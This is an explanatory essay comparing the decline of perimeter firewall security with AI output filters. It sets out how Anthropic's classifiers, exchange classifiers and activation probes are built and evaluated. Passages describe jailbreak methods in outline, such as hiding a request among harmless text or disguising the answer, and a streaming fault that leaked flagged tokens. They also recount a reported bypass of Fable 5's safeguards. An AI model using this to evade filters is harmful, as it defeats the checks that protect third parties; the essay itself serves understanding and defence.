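# What the decline of perimeter network security implies for AI output filters

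## What a firewall does and what an output filter does

A firewall is a device or program that allows or blocks network traffic according to rules. For roughly two decades, companies protected their networks mainly with a firewall at the edge and largely trusted whatever was inside. This design is called perimeter security. Companies later stopped treating it as their main defence because insiders, disguised traffic and intruders who moved between internal machines all defeated it.

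AI companies now use output filters to check a model's answers and block harmful ones before they reach the user. These filters are separate from the model's own refusals. Some of the most capable models are available to the public only because they have them. The history of the firewall is an imperfect precedent, because a firewall mainly keeps attackers out of a system, while an output filter stops harmful content from leaving it.

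### One connection through a firewall

Computers exchange data over a network in small packets. Each packet carries the address of its sender and the address of its destination, and usually two port numbers as well. A port is a number that identifies a particular service on a machine: web servers traditionally listen on port 80 and mail servers on port 25. A basic firewall decides on the strength of these labels and ignores the contents. Its instructions form a ruleset, which in a very small company might look like this:

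| Direction | From | To | Port | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound | Any internal machine | Any outside machine | 80 (web) | Allow |
| Inbound | Any outside machine | The company's mail server | 25 (mail) | Allow |
| Either | Any | Any | Any | Block |

Some firewalls check traffic against a list of rules in order and apply the first rule that matches, so a last rule that blocks everything will stop whatever the earlier rules have not allowed. *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* (Scarfone and Hoffman, 2009), the firewall handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends this practice, which engineers call deny by default.

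In their example, a computer with the internal address 192.168.1.100 tries to connect to an outside machine, 192.0.2.71, on port 80. The firewall checks the attempt against its ruleset and finds a rule that permits it. It then adds an entry to a second table, the state table, with both addresses, both ports and the word "initiated". Once the two machines have completed a short opening exchange, the entry changes to "established", and the firewall then passes all traffic that matches it. The web server's reply is allowed in because the internal computer started the connection.

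The last rule blocks an outsider who tries to open a connection to the same computer. The outsider could instead forge a packet whose header marks it as part of an existing connection. A firewall that keeps a state table drops this packet because the table has no matching entry.

Scarfone and Hoffman observe that most organisations apply looser rules to outgoing traffic than to incoming traffic, because their staff need a wide range of services on millions of outside machines. Traffic between two internal machines often never crosses the firewall.

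The ruleset also treats an employee connecting from a hotel as an outsider. Companies give such employees access through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that extends the internal network across the public internet. A program on the employee's laptop contacts the company's VPN gateway, which often runs on the firewall, and the employee logs in with, for example, a password or a hardware token. The laptop can then reach internal machines much as if it were in the office. Administrators can restrict each user to particular resources, but the NIST handbook describes this as an option for organisations that need such fine control.

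Newer firewalls also read the contents of traffic. An application firewall can detect a forbidden type of email attachment, or chat messages sent over the port for web pages. A web application firewall sits in front of a website's server and screens the requests that visitors send. Critics of AI filters often refer to this type of firewall.

### One question through an AI service

The model in an AI service is usually a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to write replies to the text it receives. Developers train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, whereas filters are separate programs around it. An input filter checks what goes into the model, and an output filter checks what comes out. Most filters are classifiers, which are trained models that score text as harmful or harmless.

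The AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, which also covers the later Fable 5.1, classifiers run on every request. They look for offensive cybersecurity, much of the biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and a few specialised tasks in AI development. They check everything the model reads, including web search results and attached files, so a user can trigger a block with text that somebody else wrote.

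If the question passes, the model begins to write. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers that react to harmful output as well as harmful requests, so a block can come in the middle of an answer. Some output filters check only the answer. An exchange classifier, one of the designs in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), evaluates the answer together with the conversation that led to it, because a disguised harmful reply may look harmless on its own.

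When no classifier fires, the user receives the answer and has no reason to notice the filter. When one fires, the service by default sends the request to a less capable Claude model and tells the user about the switch. If the user has turned off switching, the conversation pauses instead. Programs that call the model directly get a signal that the model has stopped, unless their developers have set up a fallback.

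A firewall rule about addresses and ports either matches a packet or doesn't, and an administrator can see why. A classifier estimates whether a request or answer is harmful, and it errs in both directions. A false positive is a harmless request or answer that the filter blocks. Anthropic deliberately accepts many false positives, setting its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Users can also deliberately cause the opposite error with a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model or its filters to allow what they should refuse. Most jailbreaks work only on a narrow range of harmful requests. Developers worry far more about universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a domain such as cyberattacks.

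### Where the two correspond

| | Firewall at the perimeter | Output filter |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | The company's own machines and data | People outside the service whom a user could harm with the model's help |
| Where the gate stands | Between the internal network and the internet | Between the model and the user |
| Who attacks | An outsider who wants to get in | A user who wants forbidden content to come out |
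| What the gate examines | Addresses, ports and the state of the connection; in newer products also contents | The meaning of a text, sometimes with the conversation around it |
| What counts as a breach | Forbidden traffic reaches an internal machine | A harmful answer reaches the user |
| How trusted people get past | A VPN | A trusted access programme, which gives vetted users a model with fewer filters |

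The main difference is in the first and third rows. A company that buys a firewall is protecting itself and bears much of the loss if the firewall fails, whereas an AI company that filters answers about pathogens is mostly protecting strangers. The AI company's attacker is also a customer, already connected to the service and entitled to send it questions. A rule can't simply block that person the way a firewall blocks an unknown machine, because the service exists to answer its customers' questions.

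Firewalls can also inspect the traffic leaving a network, which engineers call egress filtering. Scarfone and Hoffman warn against treating one side of a firewall as always "protected" and the other as always "unprotected", because when an organisation uses a firewall to stop certain traffic from escaping to the internet, the protected side is the outside. One standard use of egress filtering is to block outgoing packets with false sender addresses, which makes it harder for an intruder to use the organisation's machines to attack others. Like an output filter, this benefits third parties.

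Data-loss prevention is even more closely related to output filtering. Washington University in St. Louis' *Data Loss Prevention (DLP)*, citing NIST, defines it as strategies and programs that detect and prevent the unauthorised use and transmission of sensitive data. *Data Loss Prevention* (Liu and Kuhn, 2010) described a typical enterprise that sent and received millions of emails and moved thousands of files every day, and reported that companies still kept suffering massive leaks.

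Even this related tool looks for different things than an output filter does. A company can at least list the customer records or design documents that must not leave, and Liu and Kuhn advise organisations to begin by understanding what sensitive data they hold. An AI company can't make such a list, because the model composes each answer when asked, in any of countless wordings, and the dangerous part may be reasoning that exists in no document.

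The difference in direction does not settle which lessons carry over, so each failure of the perimeter has to be examined separately. Disguise is a problem for any filter that has to recognise what passes through it, whichever way the traffic flows. But an intruder can spread from one office computer to the next only after getting inside, and it is less obvious what would correspond to the intruder in a conversation with a chatbot.

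### Main defence or one layer

Several people in computer security have already compared AI filters with older kinds of protection. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, approached the matter from theory. Their word for filtering is censorship, and they define it as a function applied to a text x:

f(x) = x if x ∈ P, and f(x) = x′ otherwise.

Here P is the set of permissible texts and x′ is a permissible substitute, such as an apology. The formula would describe a firewall nearly as well if we replaced texts with packets and the apology with a dropped packet. The difference is in how one decides whether something belongs to P. Glukhov and colleagues separate syntactic constraints, which a program can check by looking for a pattern (such as any word on a list of slurs), from semantic constraints, which concern meaning (such as a ban on instructions for illegal acts).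 A basic firewall's rules are syntactic, while AI companies mostly want output filters to enforce semantic constraints.

Glukhov and colleagues conclude that providers should treat filtering as a computer security problem, rather than a machine learning problem that better classifiers will solve. They base this partly on proofs about what no semantic filter can reliably detect. Computer security often has to manage risks it cannot eliminate, and they name access controls and user monitoring among its standard tools.

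In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a talk at the 2025 Black Hat security conference, David Brauchler of the security firm NCC Group compared AI guardrails to web application firewalls. "Guardrails" is the industry's loose word for filters and similar checks. He asked his audience to imagine that engineers had invented the web application firewall in 1991, when web pages were static, and had kept it as their first and often only line of defence as the web grew more complicated. Vulnerabilities would have persisted behind it. He argued that AI developers have taken the same path. One of his slides reads "Guardrails Are Not Security Boundaries!" He reasons that guardrails are statistical measures without hard guarantees, so they should supplement firmer controls rather than replace them. According to NCC Group's summary of the talk, Brauchler also complained that many developers use guardrails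 as a first-order control.

Brauchler is mainly concerned with applications in which a model reads untrusted material and can also act, for example by buying something or restarting a server. The attacker targets the application and its users by hiding instructions in a web page or a product review, a technique called prompt injection. This attack is inbound, so it is closer to what a firewall handles than a user's request to a chatbot for dangerous knowledge is. Brauchler's general point about statistical checks applies to both cases.

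Security vendors also use the comparison. In Help Net Security's *Why security teams cannot rely solely on AI guardrails*, Peter Garraghan, the chief executive of Mindgard, asks whether anyone in security would be comfortable with a web application firewall as their critical defence. In a presentation on guardrails, Mindgard likens them to such a firewall and uses the phrase "a perimeter defense". Mindgard has a commercial interest in customers doubting their filters, so its remarks are better evidence that people use the analogy than that the analogy is right.

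Brauchler and Garraghan object to using a filter as the main defence, not to filters as such. Network engineers made the same distinction. Ido Dubrawsky, in *The “De-perimeterization” of Networks*, a viewpoint article for Microsoft, stressed that the move away from the perimeter did not mean removing firewalls across the board. Another layer behind a filter can catch what it misses, but if the filter is the main defence, whatever it misses is likely to get through. The decline of perimeter security is a precedent for filters used as the main defence, and it gives little reason to reject filters altogether.

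It is debatable which description fits Fable 5. Anthropic presents its classifiers as one part of "defense in depth", which combines several imperfect safeguards, including training the model to decline dangerous requests and analysing patterns of misuse after the fact. But the way Anthropic releases its models relies on the filters more than this suggests. It launched one underlying model as both Fable 5, which has the full set of filters and is open to everybody, and Mythos 5, which has some filters lifted and is open only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The current pair works the same way. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow it to make Fable available to all users. Because Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, training cannot explain why one is open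 to everybody and the other is not. The filters are in effect the main defence against the most dangerous uses by the general public.

On June 12, 2026, three days after the release, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic said that the bypass was minor and that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The order also covered Mythos 5, which has fewer filters, so the government may have been concerned about the underlying model as well as the filters. Still, the affair began with one reported bypass, and the public lost access to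 Fable 5 until July 1.

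## How companies came to stop relying on the firewall

Engineers doubted the firewall as a main defence almost as soon as they began to build it, but most companies relied on it for another two decades. Companies gradually stopped relying on it, mainly because their work no longer fitted inside a network with a single perimeter.

### A hard shell around a soft interior

During the 1980s many organisations replaced one large shared computer with a network of separate machines, sometimes tens of thousands of them, and then began to connect these networks to the internet. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, slowed the entire internet. In *The de-perimeterisation of information security*, a history based on archives and interviews, Spencer and Pizio (2023) count the worm among the incidents that made protecting connected private networks a field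 of its own, with the firewall as its symbol.

The American telephone company AT&T escaped the worm, partly by luck. Bill Cheswick's *The Design of a Secure Internet Gateway* (1990) describes the company's only official link to the internet, a single machine at Bell Laboratories that ran neither of the two programs the worm attacked. But AT&T also had a second, unguarded link, and the worm failed to cross it only because few machines at the other end had a record of it and those machines went offline in time. Around then, a sweep of 1,300 computers inside Bell Labs found that more than 300 had at least one well-known security hole. Cheswick called this combination of a guarded gateway and insecure internal machines "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy center". The gateway had kept outsiders from testing the internal machines, so nobody had been forced to fix them.

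He assumed that attackers might break the shell, so he designed the replacement as two machines joined by a private link. The outer machine faced the internet and held nothing secret. The inner one offered the outer one only three services: delivering mail to approved machines, passing on logins after an identity check, and keeping logs. An intruder with full control of the outer machine would still have had to get past the inner one.

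Cheswick also listed threats the new gateway could not stop. Insiders could easily bring in infected programs, and in a company as large as AT&T somebody might always open another connection to the outside. He wrote that locking the front door achieves nothing "if the back wall of the house is missing". His best answer to infected programs was to keep scanning the internal machines for security holes.

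Companies adopted the firewall anyway because configuring a large number of machines securely was difficult, and guarding one gate was a way around the problem. Spencer and Pizio cite a 1994 workshop of the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees the internet's technical design. The workshop's report gave this reason for the firewall's appeal, but participants found firewalls "a very emotional topic" because some of them feared that a gate would give organisations a false sense of security and make them careless about everything behind it.

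Output filters have a similar appeal. A developer who can't get a large model to refuse reliably can still add a separate check on its output. The worry from 1994 also applies, because a developer with a good filter has less reason to keep working on the model.

By the end of the 1990s, firewalls no longer suited the way companies used their networks. Steven Bellovin pointed out in *Distributed Firewalls* (1999) that relying on a conventional firewall means assuming that everyone inside it can be trusted and that anyone outside may be an enemy. He was criticizing the field from within, having helped set up the AT&T gateway and written a book on firewalls with Cheswick. By then, companies were letting business partners into parts of their networks through "extranets". The company firewall protected employees working from home only while their VPN was on. Encryption was also spreading, and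 firewalls generally lack the keys to read encrypted traffic.

Bellovin proposed keeping a single central policy but having every machine enforce it. With email, for example, a conventional firewall lets outside connections reach only the company's mail server, but any internal machine can open a mail connection to any other. An intruder who takes over one machine can therefore attack faulty mail software on all the rest. In Bellovin's design, each internal machine accepts mail connections only from the mail server, which must identify itself with a cryptographic certificate, a digital credential that is hard to forge. An administrator could also issue new certificates together with a security update, so that a computer that missed the update would count as an outsider even if it was in the head office.

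Bellovin disagreed with some colleagues who had concluded that firewalls were obsolete, or would be once everybody used encryption. Nine of the 13 security advisories that the response centre CERT published in 1998 concerned buffer overflows, in which an attacker feeds a program more data than it has room for. Encryption and passwords do nothing against such bugs, but a firewall keeps hostile connections away from most of the buggy programs. Many older programs also had no strong way to check identity and were never going to get one. So as early as 1999, Bellovin thought that location is a poor reason to trust a machine but that firewalls are worth keeping.

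### The Jericho Forum

In 2001 Jon Measham, a security researcher at Britain's Royal Mail, coined the term "de-perimeterised" to describe the change in a paper called "Value-less security". According to Spencer and Pizio, his main example was a cash machine with an ink canister that ruins the banknotes if a thief breaks the machine open. The bank can then use lighter machines and put them in more places, which earns it more than the cash in any one machine is worth. Measham concluded that a company should work out what is valuable, and to whom, before deciding what to build around it.

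A group of corporate security chiefs took up the idea and founded the Jericho Forum, named after the biblical city whose walls fell. Many accounts date the forum to 2004, when its work became widely known, but Spencer and Pizio put its founding in 2003. The founders worked for companies such as Royal Mail, BP, Standard Chartered Bank and the chemicals company ICI.

Their first complaint was that nobody could manage the firewall any longer. Paul Simmonds, one of the founders, recalled that in the 1990s the drug company AstraZeneca had 137,000 active network addresses inside its perimeter and about 2,500 firewall rules. He did not know what the rules were for, and nobody had documented them. In 2004 he compared the corporate border to a sieve that kept out "the lumps" (unskilled attackers and floods of junk traffic) but let many other threats through.

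The forum also argued that the perimeter got in the way of business. Oil companies needed data from the firms that carried out their seismic surveys and maintained their rigs, and some of their staff worked on other companies' premises. Paul Dorey, who ran security at Barclays and later at BP, said that employees needed to use outside systems and that outsiders needed access to the company's. Outsourcing and mobile work added to the traffic in both directions. Dorey also remembered that setting up a private link to a new country could take a year, when the business could have started the next day over the internet. John Meakin of Standard Chartered gave the deliberately extreme example of Baghdad, where a bank would not want to build a full office with its own network because it might have to leave in a hurry.

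In 2007 the forum published eleven principles it called commandments. One was that protection should be specific and appropriate to the asset at risk, and another was that security mechanisms should be simple and easy to manage on a large scale. The forum declared that de-perimeterisation "has happened, is happening, and is inevitable". It still listed firewalls among the technology it wanted, but on individual devices instead of at the edge of the network. Members spoke of "shrinking perimeters", and Simmonds argued that a perimeter that has shrunk to a single asset is no longer a perimeter.

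The forum's members were also large customers, and they used their buying power with manufacturers. Simmonds summed up their message as saying that thirty global organisations with big budgets would buy the right products if somebody built them. Spencer and Pizio observe that the forum presented the experience of global corporations as the future of business in general. A firm with one office and few partners had different needs, and so had less reason to agree.

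The US military was working towards a similar design. Its "Black Core" architecture encrypted traffic from end to end so that a sensitive network could extend across hostile territory. Spencer and Pizio suggest this precedent may have prepared the American government for what came later.

### From Aurora to a federal mandate

In January 2010 Google disclosed that intruders had broken into its corporate network and stolen intellectual property. Google had discovered the attack in December 2009, traced it to China and found that at least twenty other large companies had also been targeted. Security researchers named the campaign Operation Aurora. The attackers exploited a flaw in Internet Explorer that Microsoft had not yet fixed. An ordinary firewall offered little protection because it allows the outgoing web connections that employees' browsers make.

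Later that year John Kindervag, an analyst at the research company Forrester, published two reports on what he called zero trust, a design in which no request is trusted because of where it comes from. Spencer and Pizio find little in them that was technically new, and Kindervag credited the Jericho Forum in a footnote. But he supplied a memorable name and a simple rule that security vendors could use to sell products. He also recalled his generation's motto that a network should be like an M&M, hard on the outside and soft in the middle. By 2010 people remembered the soft centre as a goal, although Cheswick had meant it as a warning.

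Google became the best-known company to put the idea into practice, in a programme called BeyondCorp. Popular accounts often trace BeyondCorp to Aurora. *How Google adopted BeyondCorp*, by three Google employees (Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams, 2019), gives a broader explanation and does not mention Aurora. According to the paper, the company had come to see the perimeter model as a problem by 2011. Several of the reasons concern ordinary work. More employees were working from home, hotels and buses, and a VPN was awkward on phones and tablets. Contractors worked in Google's offices but needed only a few internal systems. Google was also using more cloud services run by other companies, which were outside its network perimeter.

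Google also gave security reasons. Staff regularly brought vulnerable or already compromised laptops and phones inside the perimeter, and the company worried about relying on the perimeter alone. Aurora would have added to that worry, but the way Google's staff worked was also a reason to rely on the perimeter less.

*BeyondCorp* by Ward and Beyer (2014), the first paper on the programme, began from the fact that virtually every company used firewalls to enforce perimeter security. An attacker who breached the perimeter could then reach a company's privileged internal network with relative ease. Google responded by removing the internal network's privileges and moving its corporate applications onto the internet. An employee at headquarters now gets no more access than the same employee in a coffee shop, because access depends on the person and the device.

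Tishbi and colleagues reported that Google needed several years to put most of the basics of this change in place. It had to win the support of its executives early, correct its records of employees and devices, and manage exceptions for systems that did not fit. Few companies have Google's engineers, so its success showed that a large organisation could work this way, but not that an ordinary one could easily do the same.

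The US government turned the idea into a standard. In 2020 NIST published a definition of zero trust architecture, Special Publication 800-207, which traced the concept back to the Jericho Forum and described a shift from trust based on network location to evaluating each transaction separately. In May 2021 President Biden gave the heads of federal agencies 60 days to draw up plans for adopting zero trust. In January 2022 the White House's Office of Management and Budget set goals that agencies had to meet by the end of September 2024.

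### What companies gave up

Not everybody accepted that the perimeter was dying. In March 2010, two months after Google disclosed the Aurora intrusion, the analyst Mike Rothman dismissed the Jericho Forum as irrelevant in *FireStarter* (2010). "Obviously the perimeter was changing, but it clearly was not disappearing," he wrote. He found most of the Forum's commandments too obvious to need stating. He thought de-perimeterisation suited almost only public cloud computing, in which a company rents machines it shares with other customers.

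In the comments under his post, one member of the forum denied that the group had ever wanted to dismantle firewalls. Another, Andrew Yeomans, argued that one small crack in the wall could expose everything behind it. He wrote that companies already protected the data on laptops and memory sticks directly, so they could do the same in their data centres.

The two sides agreed on a good deal. Rothman replied that the network could not provide all the protection a company needs, and that he had never said it could. He wanted security specialists to concentrate on protecting data wherever it was. A colleague at his firm accepted that the traditional perimeter was long dead, but called de-perimeterisation a silly term because perimeters were moving and closing in around data and individual systems. This is close to what the forum meant by shrinking perimeters.

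They disagreed about how much had already changed. Rothman thought the forum had predicted a collapse that never came, and the firewall's survival supports him. But he also expected that within five to seven years companies would no longer know where their data was or what kind of machine would be using it. In that case, his exception for the public cloud would cover much of ordinary business, and the forum's error would seem to be mainly its timing.

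To the extent that companies stopped relying on the firewall, they stopped basing trust on network location. Under perimeter security, a laptop could often reach the payroll server because it was in the office. Under zero trust, the same laptop gets access only if the company can verify who is using it and that the device is secure. A firewall can still block uninvited connections from outside. The VPN lost more of its importance than the firewall did, since its purpose was to bring remote machines inside the network, and Google set out to let every employee work without one.

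This change has no exact counterpart in an AI service, because a chatbot's users get no special trust for being in a particular building. The closest equivalent is trusting whatever has passed a filter. A company does this when it treats an answer as harmless because no classifier flagged it, or when it offers a dangerous model to everybody because it has a classifier in place. The history of perimeter security is evidence against this reasoning.

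### The gate as a target

Firewalls and VPN gateways, which security specialists call edge devices, are computers that run complicated software and must be reachable from the internet to work. An attacker who finds a flaw in that software can take over a machine that is already connected to the internal network and may handle employees' passwords.

Several organisations publish yearly figures on how intruders get in. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, mostly from 2025. Eclypsium (2026), a company that sells protection for network equipment, quotes the report's figure for edge devices, and SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR Flags Major Patch Delays on VPNs, Edge Appliances* covered the previous year's edition. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on break-ins that Mandiant, a part of Google, investigated in 2025. The percentages have different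 bases, so they can't be compared directly.

| Source | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon, 2026 edition | Breaches that began with a flaw in any software, leaving out cases of error and misuse | 31% |
| Verizon, 2026 edition, quoted by Eclypsium | Breaches that involved VPNs, firewalls, routers or switches | 5%, up from 1.5% |
| Verizon, 2025 edition, reported by SecurityWeek | Edge devices and VPNs as a share of the targets when attackers exploited a flaw | 22%, up from 3% |
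| Mandiant | Intrusions with a known starting point that began with a flaw in any software | 32% |

Verizon announced in *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) that software flaws had overtaken stolen credentials as the most common way for attackers to get in, for the first time in the report's 19 years. Much of that software is unrelated to firewalls. In Mandiant's investigations, attackers most often exploited flaws in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft that ran on web servers open to the internet. Part of the rise from 1.5% to 5% comes from a change in how Verizon classifies remote-access cases. By these figures, attackers target the perimeter more often than they used to, but most breaches still begin elsewhere.

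Attacks on edge devices can be unusually hard to detect. *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher's (2026) summary of Mandiant's findings, explains that VPN gateways and routers typically lack the monitoring software that companies install on laptops and servers. Spies using a malicious program called BRICKSTORM exploited this gap to stay hidden in some networks for nearly 400 days. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they noticed the intruders, they could no longer find out how the break-in had started. Spies can also use a compromised gateway to copy the traffic that passes through it, including unencrypted passwords, so they may not need to go any further into the network.

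Mandiant describes one group that did go further. It exploited a flaw in a security appliance that protected the edge of a company's network, installed its own software on the appliance, and collected login details from it. The group used those details to connect through the company's VPN, then moved on to the backup systems and the servers that ran the company's virtual machines.

Companies have trouble repairing flaws fast enough. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, in edge devices and in other software. Verizon found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time for a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. Even a prompt repair may come too late, because Mandiant estimates that attackers in 2025 began to exploit a flaw on average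 seven days before the manufacturer released a patch. Pat Opet, the head of security at JPMorganChase, told a 2026 conference that half of the critical flaws the bank had dealt with in the past year were in perimeter devices. Eclypsium, which quotes him, has a commercial interest in the subject, but Opet was speaking as a customer.

This part of the history applies only partly to output filters. A classifier has to read text that an attacker may have written, just as a firewall has to handle packets that an attacker may have sent, so attackers can keep probing both. But someone who fools a classifier normally gets forbidden answers from the model, not control of a computer inside the AI company from which to collect passwords and attack other machines.

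In February 2026 the US government responded to the attacks by ordering civilian federal agencies to replace edge devices that no longer receive security updates from their manufacturers. According to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*, the order, CISA's Binding Operational Directive 26-02, covers firewalls, routers, switches and other equipment that directs network traffic and provides privileged access. In a joint fact sheet, US agencies and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that state-backed attackers were using such unsupported devices to enter networks, stay there and steal data. The civilian agencies had been under instructions to adopt zero trust since 2022, but four years later they still had enough old firewalls and similar devices for CISA to order replacements.

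## How output filters are built and how well they hold

Developers of output filters start from written rules, as firewall administrators do. But a filter's rules concern the meaning of the output, so a program can't apply them directly. The developers instead use the rules to produce a large set of examples and train a classifier on those.

### From written rules to a blocked answer

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built such a filter to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the filter should block and allow. For chemical weapons, it classes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production as harmful, and listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless. The researchers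 consider the harmless entries essential because they keep the classifier from blocking too many innocent requests.

A language model then writes the examples. These include dangerous requests and answers as well as innocent ones, so the researchers use a version they have not trained to avoid harm. They create more examples by translating these, rephrasing them and combining them with known types of jailbreak, and they use a model to generate further attacks. They also add harmless material collected from contractors. If a new threat appears, they can edit the constitution and generate new examples.

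The 2025 system used these examples to train two classifiers, one for the user's request and one for the model's answer. The output classifier has to work while the model is still writing, because users expect to see the beginning of an answer at once. A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. After each token the classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer, including the part the model has not yet written, will be harmful. If y = 1 stands for a harmful answer and t₁, …, tₖ are the tokens so far, the system stops the answer as soon as

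p(y = 1 | t₁, …, tₖ) > θ.

The developer chooses the threshold θ. A lower threshold stops more harmful answers but also more harmless ones. The classifier is trained on labelled answers and penalised at every token for the distance between its estimate and the answer's label, so it learns to recognise a harmful answer early.

The service then ends the answer or, as with Fable 5, passes the request to a weaker model. Either way, the filter depends on the software around it. During Anthropic's tests, a fault let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. One participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak until the researchers traced the result to this fault.

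### The 2025 filter and its price

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version, a practice called red-teaming, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get the model to answer ten dangerous questions. The researchers estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. When the researchers required about as much detail as the unprotected model gave, nobody got more than six answered.

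That version also refused too many harmless requests to be usable in a public service. The researchers then trained a more practical filter with a new constitution for chemical weapons. With this filter, the system refused over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts kept out of the training data, compared with 14% for the model alone. The filter raised refusals on real Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points, about four in every thousand requests, and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model.

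The 3,000 hours and the 0.38 points therefore come from different filters. Human attackers tested the strict prototype, while the evidence for the practical version came from automated tests. A developer can make almost any filter look strong by making it refuse many requests, so a robustness figure means little without the same filter's refusal rate.

### The redesign of January 2026

In Anthropic's further attacks on the two-classifier design, testers found they could hide a request among harmless material or have the model disguise its answer. Disguise usually made the model's answers worse, though how much worse varied widely. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's researchers replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the request and the answer together to catch such disguises.

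The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computing than the pair. To reduce this, the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of it as a screen. The screen checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic in this version, to the larger classifier, which decides whether to block. The screen can be oversensitive because a false alarm at that stage only uses some extra computing.

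They then found a still cheaper screen inside the protected model itself. As a language model processes each token it computes many thousands of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight that it has learned and adds up the results:

zₖ = w · aₖ + b,

where aₖ is the list of activations at token k, w the list of weights and b a constant. A high z means that the text is probably harmful. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing to the bill. For one open model, the researchers calculated about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe, against about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

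A probe that reacted to each token separately would raise many false alarms, so the system averages its scores over recent tokens. Many harmful answers begin harmlessly, but the training label "harmful" applies to the whole exchange, so ordinary training would teach the probe to score harmless openings as harmful. During training, the researchers gave more weight to the tokens the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so that it could rate the opening as harmless and still detect the harm that followed.

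In the final design the probe reads all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. The system then combines their scores, with slightly more weight on the probe:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier).

The combination works better than either part alone, apparently because the two make somewhat different mistakes.

The researchers compared four designs by counting "high-risk vulnerabilities". A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

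| Design | Vulnerabilities and attempts | Per thousand attempts | Computing (two-classifier design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier as a screen, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe as a screen, then a classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

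The counts are too small to rank the newer designs. If the final design had been no better than the oldest, the expected number of vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts would have been between three and four, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The three newer designs together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the oldest design's rate. This is reasonable evidence that exchange classifiers helped, although the questions and rewards also changed between rounds.

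The fall in refusals also calls for caution. The paper contrasts the 2025 refusal rate of 0.38% with a final rate of 0.05%, which Anthropic measured by running the filter silently on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the researchers' own version of the two-classifier design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The new architecture's clearest gain is that it needs less than a twentieth of the computing.

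Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design without finding a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions at half the detail of an unprotected model. The paid testers had not found one for the preceding design either, but according to a footnote, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools. The failure of bounty participants to find a jailbreak is therefore weak evidence about what a skilled and well-equipped team could do.

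### Rare harm and false alarms

Almost all of a filter's flags can be wrong even if it flags only 0.05% of traffic. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, 50 of which are harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones while flagging 0.05% of all traffic. The filter then flags 5,000 exchanges a day, of which about 48 are harmful.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
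| Harmful | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Harmless | 4,952 | 9,994,998 | 9,999,950 |
| Total | 5,000 | 9,995,000 | 10,000,000 |

The filter wrongly flags roughly one harmless exchange in 2,000, but there are 200,000 harmless exchanges for every harmful one, so only about 1% of its flags are real. When the share of harmful exchanges (the base rate) is this low, false positives will outnumber real detections unless the filter almost never flags a harmless exchange. For half its flags to be real, it could flag only about one harmless exchange in 200,000.

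Whether that matters depends on what the company does with a flag. Blocking 5,000 answers a day disrupts one exchange in 2,000, which many companies would accept to stop 48 dangerous answers. Banning 5,000 users on the same evidence would be indefensible. A team that reviewed every flagged conversation would read about a hundred harmless ones for each harmful one.

Anthropic also uses a method that flags more conversations but blocks none. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Claude assess each conversation right after answering. On Fable 5, this caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. In the example above, 1% would mean about 100,000 false alarms a day, far too many to investigate one by one. Claude therefore also gives each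 conversation a priority score, so that human reviewers can start with the worst.

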